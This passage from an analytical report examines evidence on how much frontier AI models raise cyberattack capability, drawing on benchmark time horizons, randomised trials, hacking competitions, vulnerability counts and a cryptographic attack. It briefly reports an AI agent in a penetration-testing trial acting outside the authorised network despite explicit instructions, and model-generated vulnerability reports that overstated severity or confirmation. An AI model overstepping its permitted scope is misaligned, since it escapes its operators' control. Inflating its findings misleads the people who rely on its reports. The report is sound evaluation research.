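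Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both of AISI's trends. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. It does not appear to have published a revised doubling time since. In December, AISI described "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", but it based this on the Zero Energy range, and it doesn't use ranges to calculate horizons.

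AISI couldn't say exactly how far the two models had gone beyond the trend because its tasks were too short. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with AISI's low limit of 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without enough failures, AISI couldn't fit a curve showing where each model's reliability drops, so the results give a lower limit for the models' time horizons but say little about the upper limit.

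Software horizons have the same problem. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is eleven times the lower, or about three and a half doublings. If horizons double about every four months, this interval spans more than a year of progress.

The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and it has few timings for the six longest. If those six are easier for AI than their length suggests, a model that solves them will seem to have improved more than it has.

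In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which better predicted held-out results on METR's software tasks. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of those lengths were about equally hard for AI. Across a flat stretch like this, a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the time horizon. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Cyber tasks may not have a flat stretch in the same place, or at all. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the same line as today's.

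### What a lead over a short trend can establish

Epoch AI's trend line began in early 2025 and AISI's faster trend in late 2024, so each covered little more than a year of data when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The slope of such a short trend is uncertain, and a model's lead in months depends on that slope. For example, if the best horizon is one hour in February and a new model reaches four hours in April, the horizon has doubled twice in two months. If horizons normally double every 8 months, two doublings take 16 months, so the model is 14 months ahead of the trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, the same model is about 7 months ahead. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 within about three months.

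A lead also has to be large compared with the usual scatter of models around the line. For a new model, the range of ordinary results extends this far on either side:

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − m)² / S)

Here n is the number of earlier models, s is their typical distance from the line, x is the new model's release date, m is the average of the earlier dates, and S is the sum of the squared differences between those dates and m. The multiplier t allows for the small sample. For example, suppose six earlier models were released three months apart, and the new one came out a month after the last. If the earlier models typically missed the line by 2 months, the 90% range is about 5.4 months either way, so a 7-month lead falls outside it. A typical distance of 3 months widens the range to 8.2 months, which includes a 7-month lead. With a long record and the same 3-month typical distance, the range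 would be only 4.9 months.

Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months excludes zero, which is good evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend line, but it doesn't show how rare such a lead is. Other models released around that time were also above their trends. GPT-5.5 was above the trend on Epoch AI's index, and Clark quotes Lyptus' finding that GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 were above both of its trend lines. When several models in a row are above a straight line, the true trend may be curving upwards, in which case part of Mythos Preview's lead reflects a general acceleration.

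It is hard to tell from a short record whether a trend is a straight line or a curve. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes of growth to METR's software results. All four fitted equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. For the date when the time horizon reaches 125 years, steady exponential growth gave a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033, while a curve with a rising growth rate gave July 2028 to March 2032.

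A more basic problem, according to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026), is that benchmark data may only be able to rank models, because a small increase in score can correspond to a very large gain in real ability or to almost none. Converting points into months doesn't remove this problem for a record-breaking model. No earlier model has reached its score, so the estimate has to extend the trend line to scores where nobody knows how much ability a point represents.

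The time other models take to match a record is a better measure because it depends only on the ranking, which avoids Lewis' objection. If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead in April, models on the old trend should have caught up around November. On some tests, other models caught up sooner. According to UK AISI and CAISI, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones by late July. The best result was 7 runs in 10, one more than Mythos Preview's newer checkpoint, though some of the four may have been Anthropic's own. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about two and a half times as high on ExploitGym as Mythos Preview had in the spring. The conditions differed, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that large.

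Catching up early suggests that the trend line from early 2025 was already too shallow, or that Astra was a leap of its own. Mythos Preview's lead in April could still have been real. To decide between the two explanations, testers would need to run the models released between April and September on the same unsaturated tests, with the same budgets. A steady rise towards Astra's level would show that the trend had steepened, while scores near the old line would show that Mythos Preview and Astra were separate jumps.

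## Trials with human participants

Ranking models against each other, or against a trend line, leaves out the person using them. The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers recruit people, draw lots to decide who may use the model, and give everyone the same tasks:

effect of the model = (average result with access) − (average result without access)

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated than people who don't. It tends to spread such differences evenly, so a large gap between the groups probably comes from the model. A trial also measures what tests of the model alone leave out, such as whether people ask useful questions, notice mistakes and keep going after a failure.

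*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early human study that Meta ran that year with its model Llama 3 405B. Sixty-two employees, half of them experts in offensive security, spent an hour on hacking challenges with only a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with both the search engine and the model. Meta recorded how far each person got and how long each phase took. The study wasn't a randomised trial, because everyone did the hour without the model first. The comparison therefore couldn't separate the model's help from practice, tiredness or a difference in difficulty between the challenges.

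A crossover trial deals with most of these problems. Everyone still works both with and without the model, but some start with it and others start without it. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of developers repairing security flaws, calculated that this design needed 60 people to detect a medium-sized effect. If "medium" means half a standard deviation, as is conventional, two separate groups would need about 128 people in total, because differences in skill between people would hide more of the effect. The drawback of a crossover is that people who start with the model can still use what they learned from it when they work without it.

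### RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots

The AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a trial focused on less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. They attempted three attack chains, sequences of steps that make up a whole attack. Half of the participants had access to AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used the models as chatbots, so they had to act on the advice themselves.

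Most of the gains in completing a whole chain were not statistically significant, so they could easily be due to chance. On the two harder chains, almost nobody finished, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background.

The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people basic skills and the motivation to continue, without helping equally with every later step. This uplift could matter outside the trial if it draws new people into attempting attacks, even if few of them complete one.

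Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. They are also hard to interpret, because if AI lets weaker people finish, their slow times count in the AI group, while similar people in the other group fail and drop out of the comparison. A measure that combines success and speed partly avoids this problem. Basque and colleagues used one in a study of 48 people who worked out, without source code, what programs do. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) describes their measure as the score divided by the time taken.

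Half of the roughly 78 people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those refused (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards on, which may be less than an attacker could get without them.

### How large an effect the trial could detect

A result that isn't significant can mean that the model made little difference or that the trial was too small to show it. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. Researchers usually want 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. With n people in each group, and true success rates of p1 without the model and p2 with it, the smallest difference a trial can reliably detect is about

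2.8 × √(p1(1 − p1)/n + p2(1 − p2)/n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% risk, and 0.84, for the 80% power. RAND had about 78 people in each group. The table also gives figures for novices alone, assuming they made up half the participants.

| People compared | Detectable gain if about half finish | Detectable gain if 10% finish without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 78 against 78 | 22 points | 17 points |
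| One skill level, 39 against 39 | 32 points | 25 points |

The novices' 18-point gain is smaller than either figure in the bottom row. If AI does help novices by 18 points, a trial of this size would miss the effect roughly 45 to 65% of the time. The evidence for a difference between novices and technical participants is weaker still. If AI helped both groups equally and about half of each group finished, a 13-point difference between their gains would arise by chance about four times in ten.

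RAND's trial is therefore good evidence against a huge average gain from 2025 chatbots, but not against a moderate one. A moderate gain could still matter across many attacks.

Trials also have low statistical power when few participants succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work related to making viruses. Four people (5.2%) completed it with AI, and five (6.6%) with only the internet. The trial could have reliably detected an effect only if AI had more than tripled the completion rate. Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by scoring each step, as Meta did, but a gain on early steps may not lead to a completed attack.

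Most trials of AI assistance are about as small as RAND's. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials about 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants. A trial with two groups of 55 can reliably detect a gain of about 27 percentage points if around half the participants succeed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends accepting only a 0.5% risk of a false positive for new claims, which at 80% power requires about 70% more participants than the usual 5% risk.

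Larger trials are possible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in which researchers invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams. But the teams were split across four subject areas and three groups, so each combination had about 44 teams if they were divided evenly. Comparing two groups of that size would be hardly more sensitive than RAND's comparison between novices.

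### The same challenges with an agent

RAND then gave its challenges to the Claude Code agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Unlike the chatbots in the trial, the agent could run commands itself and react to the results. RAND found that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the trial, people had worked on the harder challenges with a chatbot for up to eight hours and almost always failed.

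The retest means that nobody can use the trial's estimates to argue that public AI adds little in 2026, though it doesn't overturn those estimates for people using 2025 chatbots. The retest reflects what AI could do in April, so the trial's result was already out of date as a guide to current tools when RAND published it on May 28.

RAND recruited no participants for this study and had no group working without AI, so it was a test of an agent rather than a second trial. The researchers ran the agent themselves, whereas a novice might fail to install it, give up after a refusal or steer it in the wrong direction. Both the models and the way of using them had changed between the two studies, so the studies can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

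A university competition gives some reason to think the switch to agents mattered. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave 41 competitors a chat assistant running Claude models, including Opus 4.1, one of the models in RAND's trial. The researchers also ran the same models as autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost about $95 to run. An agent using Opus 4.1 would have come fifth. The best agent was the top scorer among 12 combinations of model and software, each with up to three attempts per challenge, so its rank somewhat overstates its ability. Still, the models could evidently do more as agents than most competitors got from them through chat.

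A possible reason can be seen in the chat logs, where people often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this", then ran whatever the assistant suggested and sent back the output. They rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands. A person who works this way mostly passes messages between the model and the computer, which an agent can do faster.

For a novice who can install Claude Code, AI may now raise the success rate on RAND's harder challenges by close to 100 percentage points compared with having no AI. But Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were already on public sale, so they belong in the baseline for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview could not improve on a 100% success rate, so on these challenges it could only make attacks faster or cheaper. The challenges also had no active defenders. Any other advantage of Mythos Preview would have to show up on harder targets.

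### A penetration test with matched pairs

A trial from November 2026, reported in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), combined people with an agent. The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). They paired them mainly by experience and drew lots within each pair to decide who could use AI. Each participant had eight hours to attack their own copy of a simulated company network. Only the outermost part was reachable from outside, and the office, operations and core networks lay behind a firewall.

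Participants reported every weakness they could demonstrate. Two security experts graded the findings, from 1 point for information alone to 8 for complete control of a machine or its main function. Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone against the network once.

| Result | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
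| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached internal machines | 13 of 20 (65%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | No |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 2,500 trials, so 40 people were enough to establish an effect. The sample was too small to measure the effect precisely, and the 50-point gain in reaching internal machines has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 76 points.

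The choice of measure matters because the agent scored above the average of both human groups by finding weaknesses in the outer part of the network, which would have been of little use to an attacker who wanted the company's internal data. People with the same agent got further, partly because they redirected it. One participant moved it from an application where it had stalled to another that led inside, while the unaided agent kept working on the first. The unaided agent was run only once, so this is weak evidence that it couldn't get in alone.

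RAND's trial could easily have detected a 50-point gain, so low statistical power can't explain why RAND found so little and Yu and colleagues found so much. Yu and colleagues' participants had more experience, a newer model and an agent instead of a chatbot, and they earned points without finishing a whole attack. Any of these could explain the difference.

The model was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running in Claude Code. Developers usually give the name "Flash" to a smaller, faster version of a model, so a stronger model might have helped more. Yu and colleagues chose Flash partly because it seldom refused requests during authorised testing. Refusals had slowed down RAND's participants.

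The control group could not use any language model, although most penetration testers now do. In a survey for the same study, 159 of 167 people with testing experience had used such tools in the past year. The trial therefore measured what AI as a whole adds, not what this model adds to the tools people already had. It may even exaggerate the benefit of AI as a whole, because people in the control group who were used to working with AI had to do without it for the day.

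Everyone also attacked the same network design. Of the 13 people with AI who got inside, 12 entered through the same application. Two people without AI got in through a gateway that nobody in the AI group managed to exploit. On a network without the application those 12 used, the result could have been very different, and recruiting more people wouldn't have revealed this. A future trial could give each pair one of several networks.

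AI use also created more work for the experts checking the results. They examined 411 candidate findings from the AI group and 139 from the control group, and rejected about 26% and 19% respectively. The AI group's findings were therefore only a little less reliable, but there were about three times as many to check.

### Hacking competitions

Capture-the-flag competitions attract far more people than a trial can recruit. The largest comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a three-day event in November 2025 run by Hack The Box, a company that sells security training. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams, on 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. Across all challenges, the company reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that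 of the human-only teams.

Hack The Box calculated that average in an unusual way, working out the ratio for each challenge separately and then averaging the ratios. A challenge that hardly anyone solved therefore counts as much as one that many teams solved. For example, a challenge solved by one AI team and two human-only teams would count as a fourfold advantage.

A more serious problem is that the teams chose for themselves whether to use AI. Suppose AI had no effect, and experienced teams solved 40% of challenges while beginners solved 5%. If 70% of the AI teams but only 30% of the human-only teams were experienced, the AI teams would solve 29.5% of challenges on average and the human-only teams 15.5%. The AI teams would do almost twice as well only because more of them were experienced. If beginners were more eager to use AI, the comparison could instead understate its benefit.

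Comparing teams of similar rank doesn't solve this. Among the top 5%, the reported advantage fell to 1.69 times, but that figure is based on about six AI teams and 48 human-only ones. Rank is also partly a result of using AI, so matching by rank can hide some of AI's effect. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than similar human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

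Nobody can be sure that the human-only teams worked without AI. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes competition logs in which, from 2023 onwards, entrants began to quickly solve challenges that had once taken a long time. It gives AI as the most plausible main cause, and in 2026 some entrants ran AI agents in the competition. Hidden AI use in the comparison group would make AI's advantage look smaller than it is.

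Changes between years are also hard to interpret. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that two teams solved every challenge in the company's 2024 competition, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The number and mix of challenges changed too, so the company doesn't treat these counts as a fixed measure of difficulty.

The competition that Tang and colleagues studied is more useful for comparing users than for measuring how much AI helped overall, because no group was barred from using AI. Among people who knew little about hacking but had a lot of experience with AI, 64% achieved middling or high scores. Among those with little experience of either, 85% solved one challenge or none. The groups were small and based on participants' own descriptions of their experience, and people who had used AI to solve more security puzzles had presumably also had more practice with puzzles.

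### The choice of control group

A trial can give its control group a search engine alone, last year's model, a free open-weight model or help from an expert. What the trial measures depends on this choice. To estimate the uplift from a new model, researchers need to give the control group the best alternative that an attacker could get, which is the baseline defined at the start. Neither RAND nor Yu and colleagues had such a group.

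Rearranging the formula for detectable differences gives the number of people a trial would need in the invented example from the first section, where the new model succeeds 60% of the time.

| What the control group uses | Success rates compared | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% and 60% | About 11 |
| Last year's commercial model | 40% and 60% | About 95 |
| A free open-weight model | 55% and 60% | About 1,530 |

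(The formula slightly underestimates the number of people needed when groups are as small as 11.) The comparison that best measures uplift thus needs over 3,000 people, while a small team can test only whether AI is better than no AI. A trial with three groups (no AI, the best alternative and the new model) would at least show roughly how much of the new model's gain over no AI was already available from the alternative.

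Researchers also have to keep AI away from the control group. This is probably harder than withholding an experimental drug, because participants can open another chatbot on their phones. If a fifth of the control group cheats and gets the full benefit, a true 50-point gain will look like 40 points, and the trial will need about 56% more people to detect it. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest lending participants locked-down laptops, blocking websites, and letting people admit to cheating after the study without penalty.

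Participants' knowledge of which group they are in can also affect the results. People denied the model may become discouraged, while people who expect it to help may persist longer. This may explain some of RAND's "onboarding" uplift. The extra motivation should count when the aim is to predict real attacks, because attackers also know they have AI, but it distorts a comparison between two models.

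### Practice and ethics

How much people gain from AI depends on how well they use it. Tang and colleagues found that experienced AI users succeeded in 62% of their recorded tasks, and less experienced users in 27%. The participants started with a two-minute video on how to use the assistant, but an attacker may have months to practise. A short trial with untrained users may therefore understate what determined attackers could do.

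Training everyone thoroughly would bring the result closer to that long-term effect, but further from what an ordinary newcomer could do now. One of the experts interviewed complained that people often confuse these two questions. A trial could answer both by randomizing participants twice, once for access to the model and once for training. The control group needs equivalent practice with ordinary tools, or the trial will measure the benefit of the training as well as that of the model.

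Trials also have to use stand-ins for attackers, usually students, professionals or other volunteers. These volunteers have no victim or reward in mind and no fear of arrest, and they may stop when a criminal would continue. Researchers can't ethically recruit criminals instead, and novices who learn to attack in a trial keep those skills afterwards. The most informative trial of a dangerous model would give many people access to it without safeguards, which is what its developer is trying to prevent.

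Yu and colleagues confined the attacks to isolated networks, told participants what would be recorded, and let them withdraw without penalty. Of the 20 people with AI, 15 attempted at least one action outside the part of the network they had permission to test, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The agent sometimes did this despite explicit instructions. A trial therefore needs technical barriers around its network as well as rules.

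Safety concerns and commercial secrecy also limit what outsiders learn. The researchers expected that three of the 16 studies covered in the interviews would never be made public. One expert said that company reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam. Those details can completely change what an uplift figure means.

### How quickly the results age

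Researchers can rerun a benchmark on the day a new model comes out, but repeating a trial requires new participants, because people who have already solved the tasks know the answers. RAND published the results of its trial nine months after the release of GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model it tested. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimates, it would have grown about fourfold in that time.

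The model can change during a trial, leaving some participants with a different tool from others. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing far more requests while the team was designing its study, apparently after an unannounced update. Researchers can ask the developer to freeze a version, or use an open-weight model and keep their own copy.

Participants also get better at using AI, and the control group's ordinary tools acquire AI features, so repeating an identical trial a year later wouldn't isolate how much the models had improved. RAND's method of rerunning the challenges with an agent is a cheap way to tell when an old result has stopped being useful, but only a new trial can measure the current effect on people.

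The published trials provide little direct evidence about the Mythos dispute. RAND's participants and the NeuroGrid teams worked before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Yu and colleagues used a different company's model. One of the experts interviewed suggested using staged releases, in which a company gives a new tool to some customers before others. If the company drew lots for the order, researchers could compare customers who had the tool with those still waiting. Anthropic could have done this, because it released Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, but the comparison would have measured how much the model helped defenders, not attackers.

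## Vulnerabilities found in real software and reported attacks

Field evidence comes from software that people use, rather than from tasks prepared for a trial or benchmark. If a model finds a flaw that a program's maintainers didn't know about, it is very unlikely to have copied the answer from its training data, and the flaw matters outside the test. But the total number of flaws is unknown, and usually nobody has run a similar search of the same program without the new model for comparison.

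### The rise after Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. By May 22, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, the top two severity levels. Outsiders can't check most of these, because companies usually keep a flaw private until users have had time to install the fix.

Anyone can check the public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), where disclosed flaws normally receive a number. Epoch AI counted the high and critical entries from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. In a later count, Epoch AI (2026) found about 1,550 such flaws in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly high of about 490 before Anthropic announced the model.

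Figures up to November are available for all the organisations that issue CVE numbers. The table uses the monthly data in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), in which high and critical flaws averaged 1,634 a month in 2025.

| Month in 2026 | High and critical flaws published | Above the 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| January | 2,035 | 25% |
| March | 2,926 | 79% |
| April | 2,561 | 57% |
| May | 3,247 | 99% |
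| July | 5,421 | 232% |
| September | 7,748 | 374% |
| November | 7,995 | 389% |

The rise began before the announcement on April 7, and March had more flaws than April. Mythos Preview may have contributed to the March figure, because people were already using it to find bugs. But reports were growing anyway. The American standards institute NIST received about a third more CVE submissions in the first quarter than a year earlier, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*. The figures for later months also reflect other models, since OpenAI began a similar programme for trusted partners in May.

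The other organisations serve as a very rough control group for the 21. In July the 21 published at least five times their 2025 monthly average, since that average can't have been higher than the old record of 490. By the same reasoning, the other organisations together published at most about two and a half times theirs. The rise was therefore much steeper among large organisations, many of which had early access to the best models. They also had more money and staff for the search, so the comparison can't separate the effect of early access from the effect of greater resources.

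### Better models and bigger budgets

The number of flaws a search finds depends on how much it costs and how productive it is:

flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar

Anthropic's credits, worth up to $100 million, sharply raised the first term at the same time as the model changed. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June, which raised the first term again.

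Suppose a company spends $10,000 on an older model and finds 20 flaws, then spends $200,000 on a newer one and finds 200. The newer model found ten times as many flaws, but each cost twice as much to find. Neither figure shows which model is better, because the newer model had twenty times the budget and the first search had already removed the flaws that were cheapest to find.

A fixed-budget comparison could show whether a new model adds to the ability to find vulnerabilities in real software. Besides meeting the usual conditions for a fair test of two models, testers would give both the same spending limit and the same version of the same program. Neither model would have access to fixes that resulted from the other's work, and the experts checking the reports wouldn't know which model had written them. The testers would need to repeat the comparison on several programs.

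They could also learn something from the overlap. Suppose the older model finds 60 real flaws, the newer one finds 90, and 50 are the same. The newer model has found 40 flaws that the older one missed. A second run of the older model would also find some flaws that its first run missed, so the 40 should be compared with the number that such a run adds. The overlap even gives an estimate of the unknown total:

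estimated total = (60 × 90) / 50 = 108

This formula assumes the two searches are independent. But the same flaws tend to be easy for both models to find, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

### How many of the findings hold up

The CVE catalogue records flaws that someone has accepted as real, while Anthropic's own totals start with every flaw its models suspect. Anthropic's scan of open-source software shows how much the total depends on which flaws are counted. The figures come from a dashboard by Anthropic (2026) and cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models up to November 2.

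| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Sent to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix. Of the 5,087 findings sent to maintainers, 3,225 had no outside review.

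In June, when there were even fewer repairs, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data". But a low number of repairs is weak evidence that the findings are false, because several maintainers told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

The severity ratings are more doubtful. By May, outside reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real flaws but only 62% as high or critical. Software maintainers were stricter still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic's experts had agreed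 with Mythos Preview far more often in the earlier check of 198 reports, so the level of agreement depends on who judges and which findings they see.

Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also identified 18 flaws that maintainers had already fixed before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck notes that AISLE had also found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. These cases provide some of the evidence that the missing control group would have given, because they show that people would have found at least some of the flaws without Anthropic's search. They can't show what share, because nobody knows how many of the other flaws would have stayed hidden.

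### What the partners reported

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, came closest to a controlled comparison by running other leading models in the same scaffold as Mythos Preview. It found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare reports that the other models "found a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but stopped before linking them into an attack. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one severe exploit, which agrees with the benchmarks, where its lead was largest in exploitation. We can't tell from "a fair number" how many bugs only Mythos Preview found.

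Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's announcement that Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148 and an early version of Mythos Preview to 271 in Firefox 150. The twelvefold increase is more impressive because Opus 4.6 had already found some of the easier flaws before Mythos Preview searched. But Mozilla didn't hold the effort constant. Its team had been working "around the clock" on AI searches since February, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits "other AI models".

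Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. If so, the gain was in speed and volume, which still counts as uplift for anyone who can't hire elite researchers.

Epoch AI summarises two other reports. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, which would be at least 17 times as fast. The claim covers OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, so it measures how much AI speeds up the work, not how much Mythos Preview improves on other models. Amazon Web Services said that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models and helped it find further improvements in some of its best-tested code.

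### The curl test

The result from curl was much less favourable. curl is a free program for transferring data, with about 30 billion installations. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned the code for them and sent a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity. They classed three of the others as false positives and the fourth as an ordinary bug, although Epoch AI counts all four as false positives.

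curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found problems of a more advanced kind than earlier tools had, though he added that it might do better on other software.

Heavily audited software is a harder test because earlier searches have removed the easy flaws. It also comes closer to measuring uplift, since any flaw the new model finds is one the alternatives have so far missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, existing tools find 80, and a new model finds the same 80 plus 10 more. The existing tools would score 80 and the new model 90 on the original code, but 0 and 10 once those 80 flaws have been fixed.

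A poor result on audited code is harder to interpret because the model may be no better than the older tools, the code may have few vulnerabilities left to find, or the search may not have been thorough. Epoch AI suggested that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found.

The May scan missed many vulnerabilities that other people soon found, so it is unlikely that few were left to find. In June, curl's maintainers fixed 18 vulnerabilities in a single release, one of them 25 years old. Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, quotes AISLE's count, which credits AISLE with six and researchers using Anthropic's models with one. AISLE (2026), which sells this kind of search, says that Stenberg's post set off a wave of research. By November, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. The scan's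 misses could mean that Mythos Preview was no better at discovery than its rivals, or that one scan by an outsider drew out only part of its ability.

Anthropic's later scans of curl had mixed results. In September, a researcher at the company used its new OSS Scanner service to find a high-severity flaw, only the third that curl had published since 2021, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. In November, the service sent 45 more reports. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, while the other four were wrong. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the confirmation rate. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has said exactly which model the service uses, so these results aren't evidence for or against Mythos,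 but they do show that scans of the same program can produce very different results.

### The attack on HAWK

A result from July 2026, reported in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), avoids some of these problems. It is an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and nobody had deployed it. Its designers include researchers at Leiden University, which also announced the finding.

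Mythos Preview worked with one researcher for about 60 hours on an attack on HAWK, a cryptographic scheme, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, though they are weaker than their designers believed.

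The result was new, so the model can't have remembered it. It is also easy to check, because the attack runs from start to finish and Anthropic published code that demonstrates it. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used encryption standard, but that attack needs far too much data for anyone to carry it out. Since nobody could check it by running it, two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

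HAWK also provides a human baseline. Experts had reviewed it in two rounds over two years without finding this weakness. The comparison is imprecise because nobody knows how many hours they spent or whether any of them pursued the same idea.

To compare Mythos Preview with another model, someone would have to give that model the same $100,000 budget, tools and guidance, and hide the published attack from it. Anthropic reports no such test. It also says its two papers describe the strongest attacks it has found so far, so they aren't a random sample of its attempts. If it also spent $100,000 on each of nine other designs and found nothing, the cost per success would be $1 million. The HAWK result is strong evidence that Mythos Preview can do original cryptographic research, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed or how much better it is than its competitors.

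### Evidence from attackers

All these findings come from people trying to improve security. Evidence about attackers comes mainly from AI developers and security companies that investigate break-ins. The security company Recorded Future (2026) found that AI-enabled attacks had become more visible in the first half of 2026, but that most of the activity still added AI to existing methods rather than replacing them with fully autonomous operations.

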